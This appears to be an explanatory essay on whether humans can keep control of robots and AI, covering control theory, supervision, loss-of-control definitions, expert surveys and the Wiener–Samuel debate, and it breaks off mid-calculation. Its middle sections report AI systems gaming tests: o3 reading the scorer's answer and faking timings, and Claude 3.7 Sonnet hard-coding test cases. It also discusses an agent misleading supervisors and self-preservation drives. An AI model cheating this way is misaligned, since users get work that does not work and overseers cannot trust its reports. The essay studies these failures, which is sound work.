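# Whether people can keep control of increasingly capable robots and AI systems

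## What it means to keep control of a machine

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) attributed to the man in the street the assumption that a machine "must remain continually subject to man" because people made it, so they can interfere with it at any time and change its policy. Wiener rejected this assumption entirely, chiefly because machines can act faster than people can understand what they are doing. Many of the engineers who build robots today hold a more careful version of it. They expect people to stay in charge even as machines become far more capable, and they can point to a long record of dangerous machinery (lifts, aircraft, factory robots) that people mostly keep under control. Whether their expectation is reasonable depends in part on what "in charge" means, since a machine can be under control in one sense but not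 in another.

A robot is a machine that senses its surroundings and acts on them physically under the direction of a computer. A model is a neural network, a large web of adjustable numbers, that learned its behaviour from data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. An AI agent is a model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as code, web access or a robot body. These categories overlap. An arm on a car assembly line usually runs a program that an engineer can read line by line, but a household robot that folds laundry may run a model, which can't be read that way. For all of them, control means that people can find out what the machine is doing and change or stop it early enough to affect the outcome.

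### Reaching the state and seeing it

Control theory, the branch of engineering behind thermostats and autopilots, describes a machine by its state, the list of numbers that, together with future inputs, determines what it will do next. A robot arm's state includes the angle and speed of every joint. Around 1960 the engineer Rudolf Kalman divided the question of control into whether a system is controllable and whether it is observable. A system is controllable if some input can take it from any state to any other in finite time. It is observable if its outputs, measured over some period, are enough to work out its state.

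A machine can respond perfectly to its operator and still be partly out of reach. Let the state have two parts, x₁ and x₂, let u be the operator's input, and let the machine follow dx/dt = Ax + Bu with A = diag(1, 2) and B = (1, 0). Written out, that is

dx₁/dt = x₁ + u

dx₂/dt = 2x₂

The input appears only in the first equation, and x₁ does not appear in the second, so the operator cannot influence x₂ directly or indirectly. Whatever the operator does, x₂ grows as x₂(0)·e^(2t). The system also fails Kalman's general test, which requires the vectors B and AB to span the two-dimensional state space. Here both equal (1, 0), so they span only one dimension.

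Suppose the operator chooses u = −3x₁. The first line becomes dx₁/dt = −2x₁, and x₁ settles quickly to zero. Meanwhile, an x₂ that began at 0.001 grows to about 22 in five units of time. If the only sensor reads x₁, the machine appears to obey every command and come to rest.

A sensor that reads x₁ + x₂ makes the system observable. The operator can then work out x₂ and watch it grow, and can do nothing about it. The reverse defect is as bad: with B = (1, 1) the input reaches both parts, but an operator who can read only x₁ does not know when to use it. (Wiener compared this condition to ataxia, in which a patient with sound muscles cannot stand because he does not feel where his limbs are.)

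Engineers do not need to control everything in a machine, provided that whatever they cannot control settles down on its own. If the second line read dx₂/dt = −2x₂, the unreachable part would decay to zero by itself. Engineers call such a system stabilisable and are usually content with it.

Kalman's definition puts no limit on the size of the input, but real motors and brakes have limits. In the example with B = (1, 1), if u must stay between −1 and 1, the operator can no longer stop x₂ from growing once it exceeds one half. From a start of 0.1, with nobody intervening, x₂ reaches one half after about 0.8 units of time. An operator who needs a full unit to react will therefore lose control of a system that is controllable by Kalman's definition. This is why a definition of control needs the words "in time to matter". Applying the theory also requires knowing A and B. Engineers can work these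 out for a robot arm from mechanics. For a large model, they know all the arithmetic but have no agreed way of telling which combinations of its billions of numbers correspond to anything an operator would want to steer.

### Supervising a machine and answering for it

Most useful machines now work by themselves for at least part of the time. Engineers call the usual arrangement supervisory control, in which a person sets goals, watches and intervenes while the machine does the work. William Ferrell and Thomas Sheridan developed the idea at MIT in the 1960s for use with robotic arms on the Moon. A radio signal takes about two and a half seconds to go there and back, so an operator who steers the arm directly has to move it a little, wait, look, and move it again. Ferrell and Sheridan proposed sending the arm short-term goals and letting a computer on the Moon steer it. Sheridan later divided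 the supervisor's job into planning, teaching the machine, monitoring it, intervening, and learning from the result.

The same arrangement applies to a pilot with an autopilot, a remote assistant for driverless taxis, and a programmer whose coding agent works alone for an hour. In each case, a fast control loop runs inside the machine while a slower one runs through the person. The person controls only events slow enough for the slower loop to catch.

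Another sense of "control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, in which campaigners and diplomats called for "meaningful human control" before they had agreed on what it meant. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), by the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, sets two conditions for it. The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the moral reasons that the relevant people have in the circumstances, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. The "system" includes the operators and the organisation as well as the machine. The tracing condition requires at least one person in the chain of design and use to understand what the machine can do and to recognise that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

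Direct control over a machine is neither necessary nor sufficient for this. An officer who approves targets that a computer proposes, with a few seconds for each and no idea how the computer picked them, can stop every strike but still fails the tracing condition. A driverless car could meet both conditions if it brakes where a careful driver would see reason to and some engineer understands it well enough to answer for it. But this account covers responsibility, not speed or force. A system might satisfy it until someone has to stop the machine and can't.

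*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control more broadly still, as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them through a loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. The definition is so broad because much of the world is not an engineered system. A teacher, for example, can be in control of a class without any of the physical levers an engineer would look for. But this makes it a measure of human power in general, so an operator with a working off switch could count as out of control merely because the project was failing. The paper also makes a point missing from the narrower accounts, that control always belongs to somebody and exists at some level. The passenger in a driverless taxi cannot steer it, but the company can halt it and the city can withdraw the company's permit, so the claim "We will stay in control" may be true of one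 of them and false of another.

### Safety, reliability and alignment

Control is different from safety, reliability and alignment, though people often confuse them. Safety is freedom from unacceptable harm. Reliability is doing the specified job consistently. Alignment is a match between what a system pursues and what people want from it. A system can have any one of these without being under control, and vice versa.

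Control of a machine is separate from its safety and its reliability. Vanguard 1, a small satellite that the US Navy launched in 1958, stopped transmitting in 1964 and still orbits the Earth. Nobody can steer it, switch it on or bring it down, but it has harmed nobody. In Kabul on 29 August 2021, the crew of an American drone had a high degree of control over their weapon. They followed a car for hours and chose when to fire, and the missile hit the car. It killed ten civilians, seven of them children, because the people in control had mistaken an aid worker for a terrorist. A landmine can work exactly as specified decades after the army that laid it has left, when nobody controls it.

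Alignment is harder to separate from control. Some writers treat the two as one problem, because people would have little need to interfere with a system if they could be certain it pursued just what they want. Chin and colleagues cite the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who describes the problem of control as the difficulty of making very capable machines act on human intentions. The distinction is still worth keeping, because people need control most when they have given a machine the wrong goals. An off switch therefore needs to work on misaligned machines too.

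### Loss of control

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a synthesis of research, defines loss of control as a situation in which at least one general-purpose AI system is running "outside of anyone's control" and regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) quotes this definition. Confident engineers say this situation will not happen.

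Both halves of the definition exclude many cases. A robot that ignores its operator but stops when a colleague pulls the plug is still under someone's control. A runaway program that engineers end in an afternoon doesn't qualify either, because regaining control isn't costly enough. The previous edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), used the phrase "no clear path to regaining control" instead of the words about cost. Under the newer wording, a case can qualify even if everyone knows how to regain control, as long as doing so would be ruinous, such as when it requires switching off a network that hospitals and banks depend on.

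Other definitions of loss of control are broader. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), refers to people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". *Signals in the Noise* (2026) treats loss of control as a matter of degree, citing the Institute for Security and Technology's scale of warning levels from 0 to 5, and notes that a chatbot getting around a guardrail technically counts. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) found no common definition that people could widely act on in AI or other safety-critical industries, although California's Senate Bill 53 already lists loss of control among the incidents that developers of the most advanced models must identify and report.

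Much of the disagreement over whether people will "lose control" depends on how serious a failure must be to count. If a misbehaving chatbot counts, people lose control every day, and engineers who are confident that people can keep control are already wrong. Under the 2026 report's definition, those engineers can accept any number of accidents and escapes and still be right, as long as people can regain control without more harm than they can bear. The report's definition is the fairer test of what the engineers believe.

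### The case for confidence

Engineers who expect to stay in control seldom set out their reasons as an argument. Set out in full, it has eight premises:

1. Machines carry out the instructions that people give them (obedience).
2. Tests and proofs show in advance how a machine will behave (prediction).
3. A physical or digital boundary holds the machine's effects inside it (confinement).
4. A person who watches the machine can notice trouble and step in (supervision).
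5. People can switch the machine off, and it stays off (the off switch).
6. People survive the early mistakes and learn from them (correction).
7. Builders and governments hold back machines that they cannot control (restraint).
8. People could manage without the machines if they had to (the ability to do without).

The premises work as layers, so one can fail without people losing control. Suppose a faulty program sends a welding arm off its path. Obedience has failed, and perhaps prediction too. The fence still keeps the arm away from people, a switch on the gate cuts the power if anyone walks in, and a worker can press the emergency stop. The plant loses an hour, and the engineers correct the program. The argument would be weak if it needed every premise, because eight independent premises, each 90% certain, would all hold only 43% of the time.

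Adding layers of safeguards can make a complete failure much less likely, but how much less depends on whether the layers fail independently. If each of eight layers fails one time in ten, and the failures are independent, all eight fail together once in a hundred million times. If the layers always failed together, all eight would fail one time in ten, as often as a single layer.

With ordinary machinery, safety layers often fail roughly independently, because a fault such as a broken weld can't search for weaknesses in the other layers. A sufficiently capable AI agent might do so. The skill that lets it recognise a test could also help it get through a boundary or mislead its supervisor about its work, so one cause would weaken several layers together. People who are confident about keeping control reply that the layers are of different kinds. Misleading a supervisor and crossing an air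 gap take different abilities, and cleverness alone can't move a steel gate. I think this is the central dispute, and settling it depends partly on evidence about which layers have actually failed together.

The layers also depend on one another. An off switch is useful only if a supervisor knows when to press it. If supervisors catch nine failures in ten and the switch works nine times in ten, together they stop 81% of failures. This is another form of Kalman's point about seeing and reaching. Restraint depends on prediction, since builders cannot hold back a machine whose danger they have not foreseen. Correction works only if something else has kept the first mistakes small. The harder it is for people to do without the machines, the more they give up by switching them off, and under the 2026 definition, having to give up too much is itself a form of lost control.

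### Who is confident

Individual experts disagree widely about the danger from AI. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, with Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, who puts it at effectively zero. LeCun and the roboticist Rodney Brooks both expect builders to find and fix faults as they go. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, called the doomsday arguments "sci-fi" in CityNews' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026). That same month, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026).

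To find out what divides such people, Field emailed a survey to 1,090 of them, most of whom had published papers at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. About 10% (111) replied, and two thirds of those were academics. Their answers fell into two clusters. Respondents who saw AI as a "controllable tool" tended to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people overstate the catastrophic risks, and that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI. Respondents who saw it as an "uncontrollable agent" expected drives towards self-preservation to emerge and wanted researchers to worry about catastrophe. The clusters are correlations between answers, so they don't show how many respondents fall into each camp, but there are percentages for individual statements. In the table, the group columns show average agreement on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly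 agree).

| Statement in Field's survey | All who agree | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| People can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |

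Academics and industry engineers lean, on average, towards thinking the risks are overstated, yet they also slightly doubt that people could turn the machines off. The safety researchers' averages deserve less weight. They are all multiples of one seventh, which suggests that only seven people answered, and most of the safety researchers came from the same Cambridge fellowship that supported the survey.

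Field also found that 15% of respondents who knew the term "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors) thought that people can always turn an AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some of the scepticism about risk comes from unfamiliarity with the research, but people who already worry about risk could just as easily be more likely to read about it. When Field had respondents read a short passage, in most cases a warning about technology, their answers hardly changed. This result offers little support for Field's explanation, though a short passage would do little to make anyone familiar with the research.

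The longest-running survey of this kind is by AI Impacts, a research project that has polled authors at leading AI venues since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports the 2023 round, which surveyed 2,778 researchers. In one version of the question, respondents estimated the chance that human inability to control advanced AI will cause extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10%, compared with 5% for a general version that did not mention control.

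The newest round is AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. AI Impacts collected the answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio. The median for the general question had risen to 10%, and the mean was 18.3%. When AI Impacts pooled three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. People on both sides of the debate can cite these numbers, because a researcher who answers 10% takes the danger seriously but also thinks it is nine times as likely that no such catastrophe will happen. The question doesn't cover losses of control that fall short of catastrophe. Only about one in ten of the people invited replied.

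Many of the same researchers worry more about how people will use the machines they do control. In the AI Impacts survey, 83% said that AI making false information easier to spread was a cause for substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly set goals. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* summarises a smaller poll of 103 researchers by the news site Cybernews, in which 37.9% named malicious use as the main danger of the next ten years, more than named a failure of alignment.

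Neither Field nor AI Impacts reports results for roboticists as a group. Field sorted respondents into academia, industry and AI safety. AI Impacts drew its latest sample from six venues (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI and JMLR), none of which specialises in robotics. People who build robots work daily with fences, brakes and power cables, which many researchers who publish at those venues never handle, and their confidence could be higher or lower than either survey suggests.

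## Obedience to the designer's instructions

The first premise in the case for confidence is that machines carry out the instructions people give them. The strongest version is that a machine does only what its makers put into it, so any aims it appears to have are theirs. In 1843 Ada Lovelace wrote that Charles Babbage's planned calculating engine could originate nothing and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. This is very nearly true of a programmed welding arm, since every movement follows from a line of code that somebody wrote. The claim is harder to apply to machines that learn, and in 1960 two people who knew such machines well disagreed publicly about whether it still held.

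### Wiener against Samuel

Wiener's main evidence was a program that played checkers. He explained that a simple game-playing program gives fixed weights to things like captured pieces and freedom of movement, then picks the move with the highest total. Human opponents find it rigid. A learning program also searches the record of past games for the weights that fit best with winning. IBM's checkers program learned this way, and after 10 to 20 hours of play and training it could beat the man who wrote it. To Wiener, this meant that its maker no longer had fully effective control of it.

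He worried that fast machines may act before people understand them well enough for criticism to help. Learning makes this problem worse, because a designer who lets a machine improve its own policy loses track of the steps between the instructions and the result. The designer knows how the machine learns but still can't tell what a particular move is for.

Wiener then compared the machine to a slave. A slaveholder wants a slave who is intelligent enough to be useful and also wholly obedient, but "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together." He imagined a clever Greek philosopher dominating the duller Roman who owned him. This is the weakest part of his case, because the comparison does not explain where a machine would get wishes of its own. The Greek had wishes before anyone enslaved him, and his intelligence helped him get his way.

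Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who had written the checkers program, published a refutation in *Science* that September. He agreed that machines can exceed some of their designers' limits and be dangerous, but said that this is equally true of a car, which goes faster than its designer can run. What he denied was that a machine could have a will. The central lines, which Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces, amount to this argument:

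1. A machine does nothing until somebody has instructed it how to proceed.
2. Apart from the occasional malfunction, nothing comes out of it that people did not put in.
3. Any intention it seems to have is therefore the programmer's own, or a subsidiary one that follows from the programmer's by rules the programmer specified.
4. Deriving further intentions in this way never gives the machine a will of its own.
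5. The machine therefore remains subject to human will.

Samuel accepted that programs might one day rewrite their own rules, and that one machine might design a better one. But he thought none of this would give a machine a will of its own. Anyone who disagreed, he wrote, had to believe either that magic exists or that the human will is an illusion. Many philosophers would reject both options, because they think human decisions have physical causes but are still decisions.

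The larger difficulty is the claim that nothing comes out of a computer that people did not put in. Everything a computer does follows from its program and data, but people can write a program without knowing what it will do, just as they can write down axioms without knowing which theorems follow. A program that learns a game also takes in its opponents' moves, so some of what goes in comes from people other than the programmer. Even if a machine has no will, people may be unable to control it, just as they may be unable to control a flood.

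### What Samuel put into his program

Samuel, in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), had already described the program in enough detail to test his argument on it. The program looks a few moves ahead and scores the positions it could reach, on the assumption that the opponent will always choose the reply that is worst for it. In the version that learned best, the score is a weighted sum:

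S = P + w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w₁₆f₁₆

Here P measures the advantage in pieces, and each f measures another feature of the board, such as how freely the pieces can move. Samuel fixed P himself. For the f terms, he supplied 38 features and let the program choose which 16 to use, how much weight to give each, and whether it counted for or against a position.

The program learned by comparing each score with a later one. If the score a few moves later was higher than the first, the program gave more weight to the features that had counted in the position's favour. It practised against a second version of itself, which kept its weights fixed during a game and copied the first version's weights when the first version did well enough.

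After eight to ten hours of machine time, Samuel's program could play better checkers than he could. He had designed it to search for the winning weights and had not worked them out himself. In one series of 28 games, at least 20 different features had the largest weight at some point, and two of them regained that position with their signs reversed. The program's middle game became good, but its openings stayed weak and unconventional.

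The program's wins over Samuel were a smaller feat than they sound. Wiener noted in *God and Golem, Inc* (1964) that Samuel was no checkers expert and that he began to win again after some instruction and practice. According to the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*, the program was a milestone but never met the expectations set for it. Still, for a time the machine regularly beat its maker by means he had not foreseen, which is all Wiener's argument requires.

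Some of the program's unforeseen behavior was also unwelcome. In the first tests, bad play by opponents often misled it, and Samuel had to change how it learned from games that went better than expected. Later, a programming error disabled the transfer of weights between the two versions during part of the tests. Samuel's 1960 argument makes an exception for malfunctions, but that exception does not cover this error, because the computer correctly executed faulty instructions.

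Samuel also described two ways the learning could have gone wrong. If he had reversed the sign of P, the program would have played "give-away" checkers, where the aim is to lose one's pieces, and would have got better at it with practice. He noted in a footnote that, because the program learned by making early scores agree with later ones, it could also have based its scores on something that never changes, such as the number of squares on the board. The scores would then have agreed perfectly, but the program would have learned nothing about checkers. Samuel prevented this by forcing the program to include P in its scores.

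The designer can cause a machine's behaviour without foreseeing it, and can foresee it without wanting it.

| Behaviour of the checkers program | Samuel caused it | Samuel foresaw it | Samuel wanted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tries to get ahead in pieces | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Finds weights that beat Samuel | Yes | Not in detail | Yes |
| Learns the wrong lessons from bad opponents | Yes | Apparently not | No |
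| Learns to lose its pieces if one sign is wrong | Yes | Yes | No |

Samuel was right that his own choices led to all of this. But that would make the machine's aims his only if designers wanted everything they caused, and his own program is a counterexample. Wiener conceded that the designer had built in the program's unexpected intelligence "in one sense", but pointed out that a designer who had foreseen all its habits should have been able to beat it easily.

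The gap between what designers cause and what they can foresee has grown since then. Samuel's paper set aside what he called the neural-net approach, in which rewards and punishments train a randomly connected network, because he thought it much less efficient. Today's models descend from that approach. Instead of being given a list of 38 features, they form features during training from enormous quantities of text, images and recorded robot movements, most of which people produced for other purposes. Everything in a model still has a source, but people now put in a great deal without meaning to.

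Samuel did not change his mind. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called the subject "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Samuel (1981) accused Wiener of an "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation, while granting that computers had gone far beyond what Wiener expected in 1952. But he agreed with Wiener's earlier remark that the danger in machines comes from the human stupidities they embody and not from any will of their own. The two men seem to have been closer than either noticed, since a badly chosen purpose is a human stupidity that a machine can carry out without a will of its own.

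### How an objective goes wrong

Wiener gave the example of a bottle factory with a program that maximises production. The owner goes bankrupt, surrounded by bottles nobody will buy, before learning that the factory should have stopped six months earlier. Suppose that bottles sell for 10 cents, cost 6 cents to make, and find 1,000 buyers a day. If the factory makes q bottles a day, the daily profit in cents is

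10 × min(q, 1000) − 6q

Suppose a program runs a bottle factory and has been told to make as many bottles as possible. While the factory can make only 1,000 bottles a day, it earns $40 a day. Up to that point, "make as much money as possible" would lead to the same behaviour, so no test at that scale can reveal the difference between the two instructions. If engineers then triple the factory's capacity, the program makes 3,000 bottles and loses $80 a day. The instruction was wrong from the start, but it did no damage until the extra capacity let the program follow it further.

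Wiener later compared such machines to the magic in W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw". A father wishes for £200, and the money arrives as compensation for his son's death in a factory accident. A machine that learns to win war games could follow its instructions just as literally. If the rules for victory omit the survival of its own side, the machine may sacrifice that side to win on points.

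Stuart Russell makes the same argument with the story of King Midas, who asked that everything he touched should turn to gold and then found that this included his food. An objective usually covers only some of the things people care about, and a powerful optimiser will push the others to extremes if doing so improves its score even slightly. In Scientific American's *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (2016), Russell worries that AI may become "incredibly good at achieving something other than what we really want". He dismisses as silly the film version, in which machines spontaneously turn evil.

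Russell's remedy is to stop giving machines fixed objectives. A machine should instead aim to realise human values, begin uncertain about what these are, and learn about them from the choices people make. He acknowledges that this is difficult because people are inconsistent and weak-willed, they disagree with one another, and some are evil. A machine built this way treats an order as evidence of what somebody wants, so it may decline to carry out a foolish one. People are then less likely to face the Midas problem of getting what they asked for instead of what they wanted, but they have to rely on the machine's judgement of what they meant.

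Learning an objective from people can also go wrong, as a small experiment from 2017 illustrates. Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and colleagues, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, had people watch pairs of short video clips of a simulated robot and choose the better one. A network then learned to predict their choices. It assigned each clip a total reward R, and took the probability that a person would prefer clip A to clip B to be

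e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B))

If A's total predicted reward is 2 higher than B's, for example, the predicted chance that people prefer A is 88%. A second network learned movements that earned a high predicted reward. With about 900 human comparisons, this method trained a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is hard to specify with a formula.

OpenAI's post *Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) describes a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object but instead moved between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to hold it. Evaluators who watched through a single camera approved, and the training reinforced what they approved of. The robot had no concept of an audience and was not trying to deceive anyone. The fault was that the training rewarded anything that looked like a grasp on camera. The researchers added thick white lines to the scene to make depth easier to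 judge.

### Cheating on tests

AI agents now find such gaps in far more complicated tasks. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system scores well in a way that defeats the purpose of the score. Sydney Von Arx, Lawrence Chan and Elizabeth Barnes of METR, an organisation that tests AI models, described several cases in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). In one, OpenAI's o3 had to make a program run faster. It searched the scoring software's memory for the correct answer, returned that, and tampered with the timing so that its program would appear fast. METR found reward hacking in about 30% of o3's attempts at one set of research-engineering tasks, where the model could usually see the scoring code, but in under 1% of its attempts at a broader set.

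By June 2026, the way evaluators scored cheating could determine a model's measured ability. METR summarises a model's ability by its time horizon, the length of task (in the time a skilled person would need) that the model completes with a 50% success rate. METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours if attempts in which the model cheated counted as failures, and at over 270 hours if they counted as successes.

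This large range does not mean that cheating made the model 24 times as capable. METR fits a curve to the model's success rate as tasks get longer, and the time horizon is the point where this curve crosses 50%. When the curve is shallow, a small change in the data moves that point a long way. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model completes 70% of four-hour tasks and 45% of sixteen-hour tasks without cheating. A logistic curve through these points crosses 50% at about 12 hours. If counting cheated runs as successes raises the two rates to 80% and 70%, the crossing moves to about 140 hours. METR did not regard its estimates for the model as robust, and it considers anything above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

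The number of cheated attempts needed to produce the high estimate matters more for the obedience premise than the estimate itself. These attempts are also a problem for Samuel's view. The intention to get a high score probably does derive from OpenAI's training, which rewarded high scores, but that doesn't help a customer whose program passes all its tests and doesn't work.

### Rules for robots

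A natural approach is to write down what a machine must never do. In 1942 Isaac Asimov gave his fictional robots three laws. A robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law, and it must protect itself unless doing so conflicts with either of the others. Asimov based his plots on the ways the laws fail. In "Runaround", the story that introduced them, a robot with an unusually strong instinct for self-protection is given a casually worded order. The instinct and the order balance out, so the robot circles a pool of selenium while two men in mortal danger wait for it.

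Alan Winfield, a roboticist in Bristol, built something like Asimov's first law into a real robot. In *Towards an Ethical Robot* (2014), Winfield, Christian Blum and Wenguo Liu describe a small robot that simulated the consequences of its next actions and chose one that would keep others from harm. Other robots stood in for people, and an area of the floor for a hole. When one "person" headed for the hole, the robot saved it. When two did, the rule didn't specify which to save, and the robot sometimes hesitated between them. It saved neither in 14 of 33 trials.

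Google DeepMind has tried rules in ordinary language, which a model reads before it decides what to do. *AutoRT* (2024), by Michael Ahn, Debidatta Dwibedi and colleagues, describes one such system, in which a language model proposed tasks for a fleet of office robots. A "robot constitution" required the model to reject tasks involving, among other things, people, animals or sharp objects. As further safeguards, the robots stopped if the force on their joints became too great, and a person with a physical off switch kept them in view.

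Pierre Sermanet, Anirudha Majumdar and colleagues at DeepMind then measured how well such rules work. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) introduces the ASIMOV benchmark, a set of situations in which a model must judge whether an action is desirable. The researchers generated the situations from images taken by real robots and from hospital reports of injuries. They also had models write constitutions. In one procedure, a model looks for situations in which a rule gives a bad result and amends the rule to allow for them. With the best generated constitution, the model's judgements matched people's 84.3% of the time, more than with human-written constitutions or with none.

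That still leaves disagreement in roughly one case in six. Some of these errors would be harmless, such as refusing a safe request, and people don't always agree with one another. The score also doesn't measure physical skill, so a robot with perfect judgement could still drop the kettle. The benchmark's successor, ASIMOV-2.0, comes closer to testing action. In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025), Abhishek Jindal and colleagues use generated videos in which a safe scene becomes dangerous, and test whether models recognise the danger and when they would step in. They also test whether models respect the limits of a particular robot's body, such as the weight it can lift.

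How well a written rule works also depends on the other text the model is given. For *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025), Sermanet and colleagues drew up dilemmas based on 824 works of science fiction and compared models' choices with those of human voters. A model without a constitution agreed with the voters 79.4% of the time, but agreement fell to 23.3% when the researchers added a few sentences designed to make it behave badly. With a constitution, agreement was 95.8% without the added text and 92.3% with it, so the constitution worked well, at least against that prompt.

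Dieter Vanderelst and Winfield found the same weakness in an ethical robot without a language model. In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (2018), a player chooses between two options, only one of which wins, and a robot that knows the answer can help. The robot predicts the outcome of each of its possible actions, scores the outcomes for the player, and picks the action with the best score, so it steers the player away from the wrong choice. Vanderelst and Winfield then made a small change to the scoring and left everything else the same. The robot competed with the player when its own winnings raised the score, and misled the player when the player's losses did.

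This change resembles Samuel's reversed sign, but in a robot that can deal with people. To protect someone, a robot has to predict what will hurt them, and it can use the same prediction to hurt them. Vanderelst and Winfield conclude that engineering alone cannot prevent such misuse and that laws have to. A person made the change, and the altered robot followed its new programmer's instructions perfectly, to the player's disadvantage, so the result doesn't show that ethical robots become harmful by themselves.

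### Whether better machines obey better

People who are confident about obedience can argue that most of these failures come from machines' stupidity, and so should become rarer as machines become more capable. Wiener's factory went on making bottles because its program didn't account for bankruptcy. A modern language model, if asked, will answer that an owner doesn't want a warehouse full of unsaleable bottles. Companies also have a strong commercial reason to fix the problem. As Russell observes in Scientific American, if one badly designed household robot cooks the family cat for dinner, nobody will buy household robots.

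There is good evidence for part of this. In *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022), Long Ouyang, Jeff Wu and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-3 on people's preferences between its answers, much as Christiano's team had trained the simulated robot. Evaluators preferred the trained model's answers to the original's about 85% of the time. They even preferred a trained model with 1.3 billion adjustable numbers to one with 175 billion but without this training, so the gain came from the training, not size. On IFEval, a test of instructions that a program can check (such as a minimum number of words), GPT-4 followed every instruction in about 77% of prompts in 2023. Anthropic reported 93.2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, though developers do not all calculate the score in the same way.

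Yet Claude 3.7 Sonnet also sometimes cheated when it could not solve a programming problem, by writing code that recognised the test cases and returned the expected answers. Anthropic acknowledged this in the model's system card, the document it publishes about a model's abilities and risks. A model can evidently be very good at following explicit instructions and still fail to do what the user wants.

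METR's study of o3 is more direct evidence against the idea that a system will do what people intend if it understands their intentions. After o3 had cheated, the researchers asked it whether its solution fitted the user's intentions, and it answered no all ten times. Unlike Wiener's factory, o3 could identify cheating as contrary to what the user wanted, but its training had still made it more likely to cheat than not.

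Training can reduce this behaviour too. Anthropic said in May 2025 that its Claude 4 models were 65% less likely than Claude 3.7 Sonnet to use shortcuts and loopholes on tasks that invite them. This large improvement is the best reason to think that obedience will keep pace with ability. However, if people give a newer model three times as many of these tasks, it will still cheat about 5% more times in total than the older one did. GPT-5.6 Sol's results also show that not every newer model has overcome the problem.

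Designers can reasonably expect a machine to obey most requests, and they can be almost certain that a programmed robot arm will. Machines obey least reliably when they are under strong pressure to get a high score, and engineers test them under that same pressure.

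## Prediction by testing and proof

A machine that sometimes disobeys is still manageable if its builders know in advance when it will disobey. The second premise in the case for confidence is that builders can predict this. Before release, they can test the machine by running it in some situations and inferring what it will do in others, or they can prove mathematically how it will behave in every situation of a certain kind.

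Tests predict a system's behavior better when later situations closely resemble the tested ones. A welding robot in a car plant moves through the same list of positions for every car body, and clamps hold each body in the same place, so engineers can test nearly the only situation the robot will work in. If the first weld on Monday is good, the ten-thousandth will probably be good too, unless a part wears out or somebody loads the wrong body.

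A household robot that runs a learned model meets a new situation with every camera image. Even a grey image of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 possible shades per pixel, can take 256^10,000 forms, a number with more than 24,000 digits. Nearly all of these are static, but the ones that look like kitchens are still far too many to test. Testers can only try a sample and hope that the model treats similar images similarly. Builders would normally use safety standards to decide which tests to run, but Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies and found that the standards for such robots lag behind the technology.

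### The rule of three

Suppose that each trial of a machine fails with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of n trials in a row without a failure is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

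p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians use the rule of three to say, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 3/n after n trials without a failure. If a robot has carried 300 trays and dropped none, its true drop rate is probably below 1%. The rate may be far lower, but it would take more trials to establish that.

In 2016 two researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, used this reasoning to work out how far driverless cars would have to travel to prove themselves. Cars in the United States were then involved in 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles. Setting 3/n equal to that rate gives

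n = 3 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

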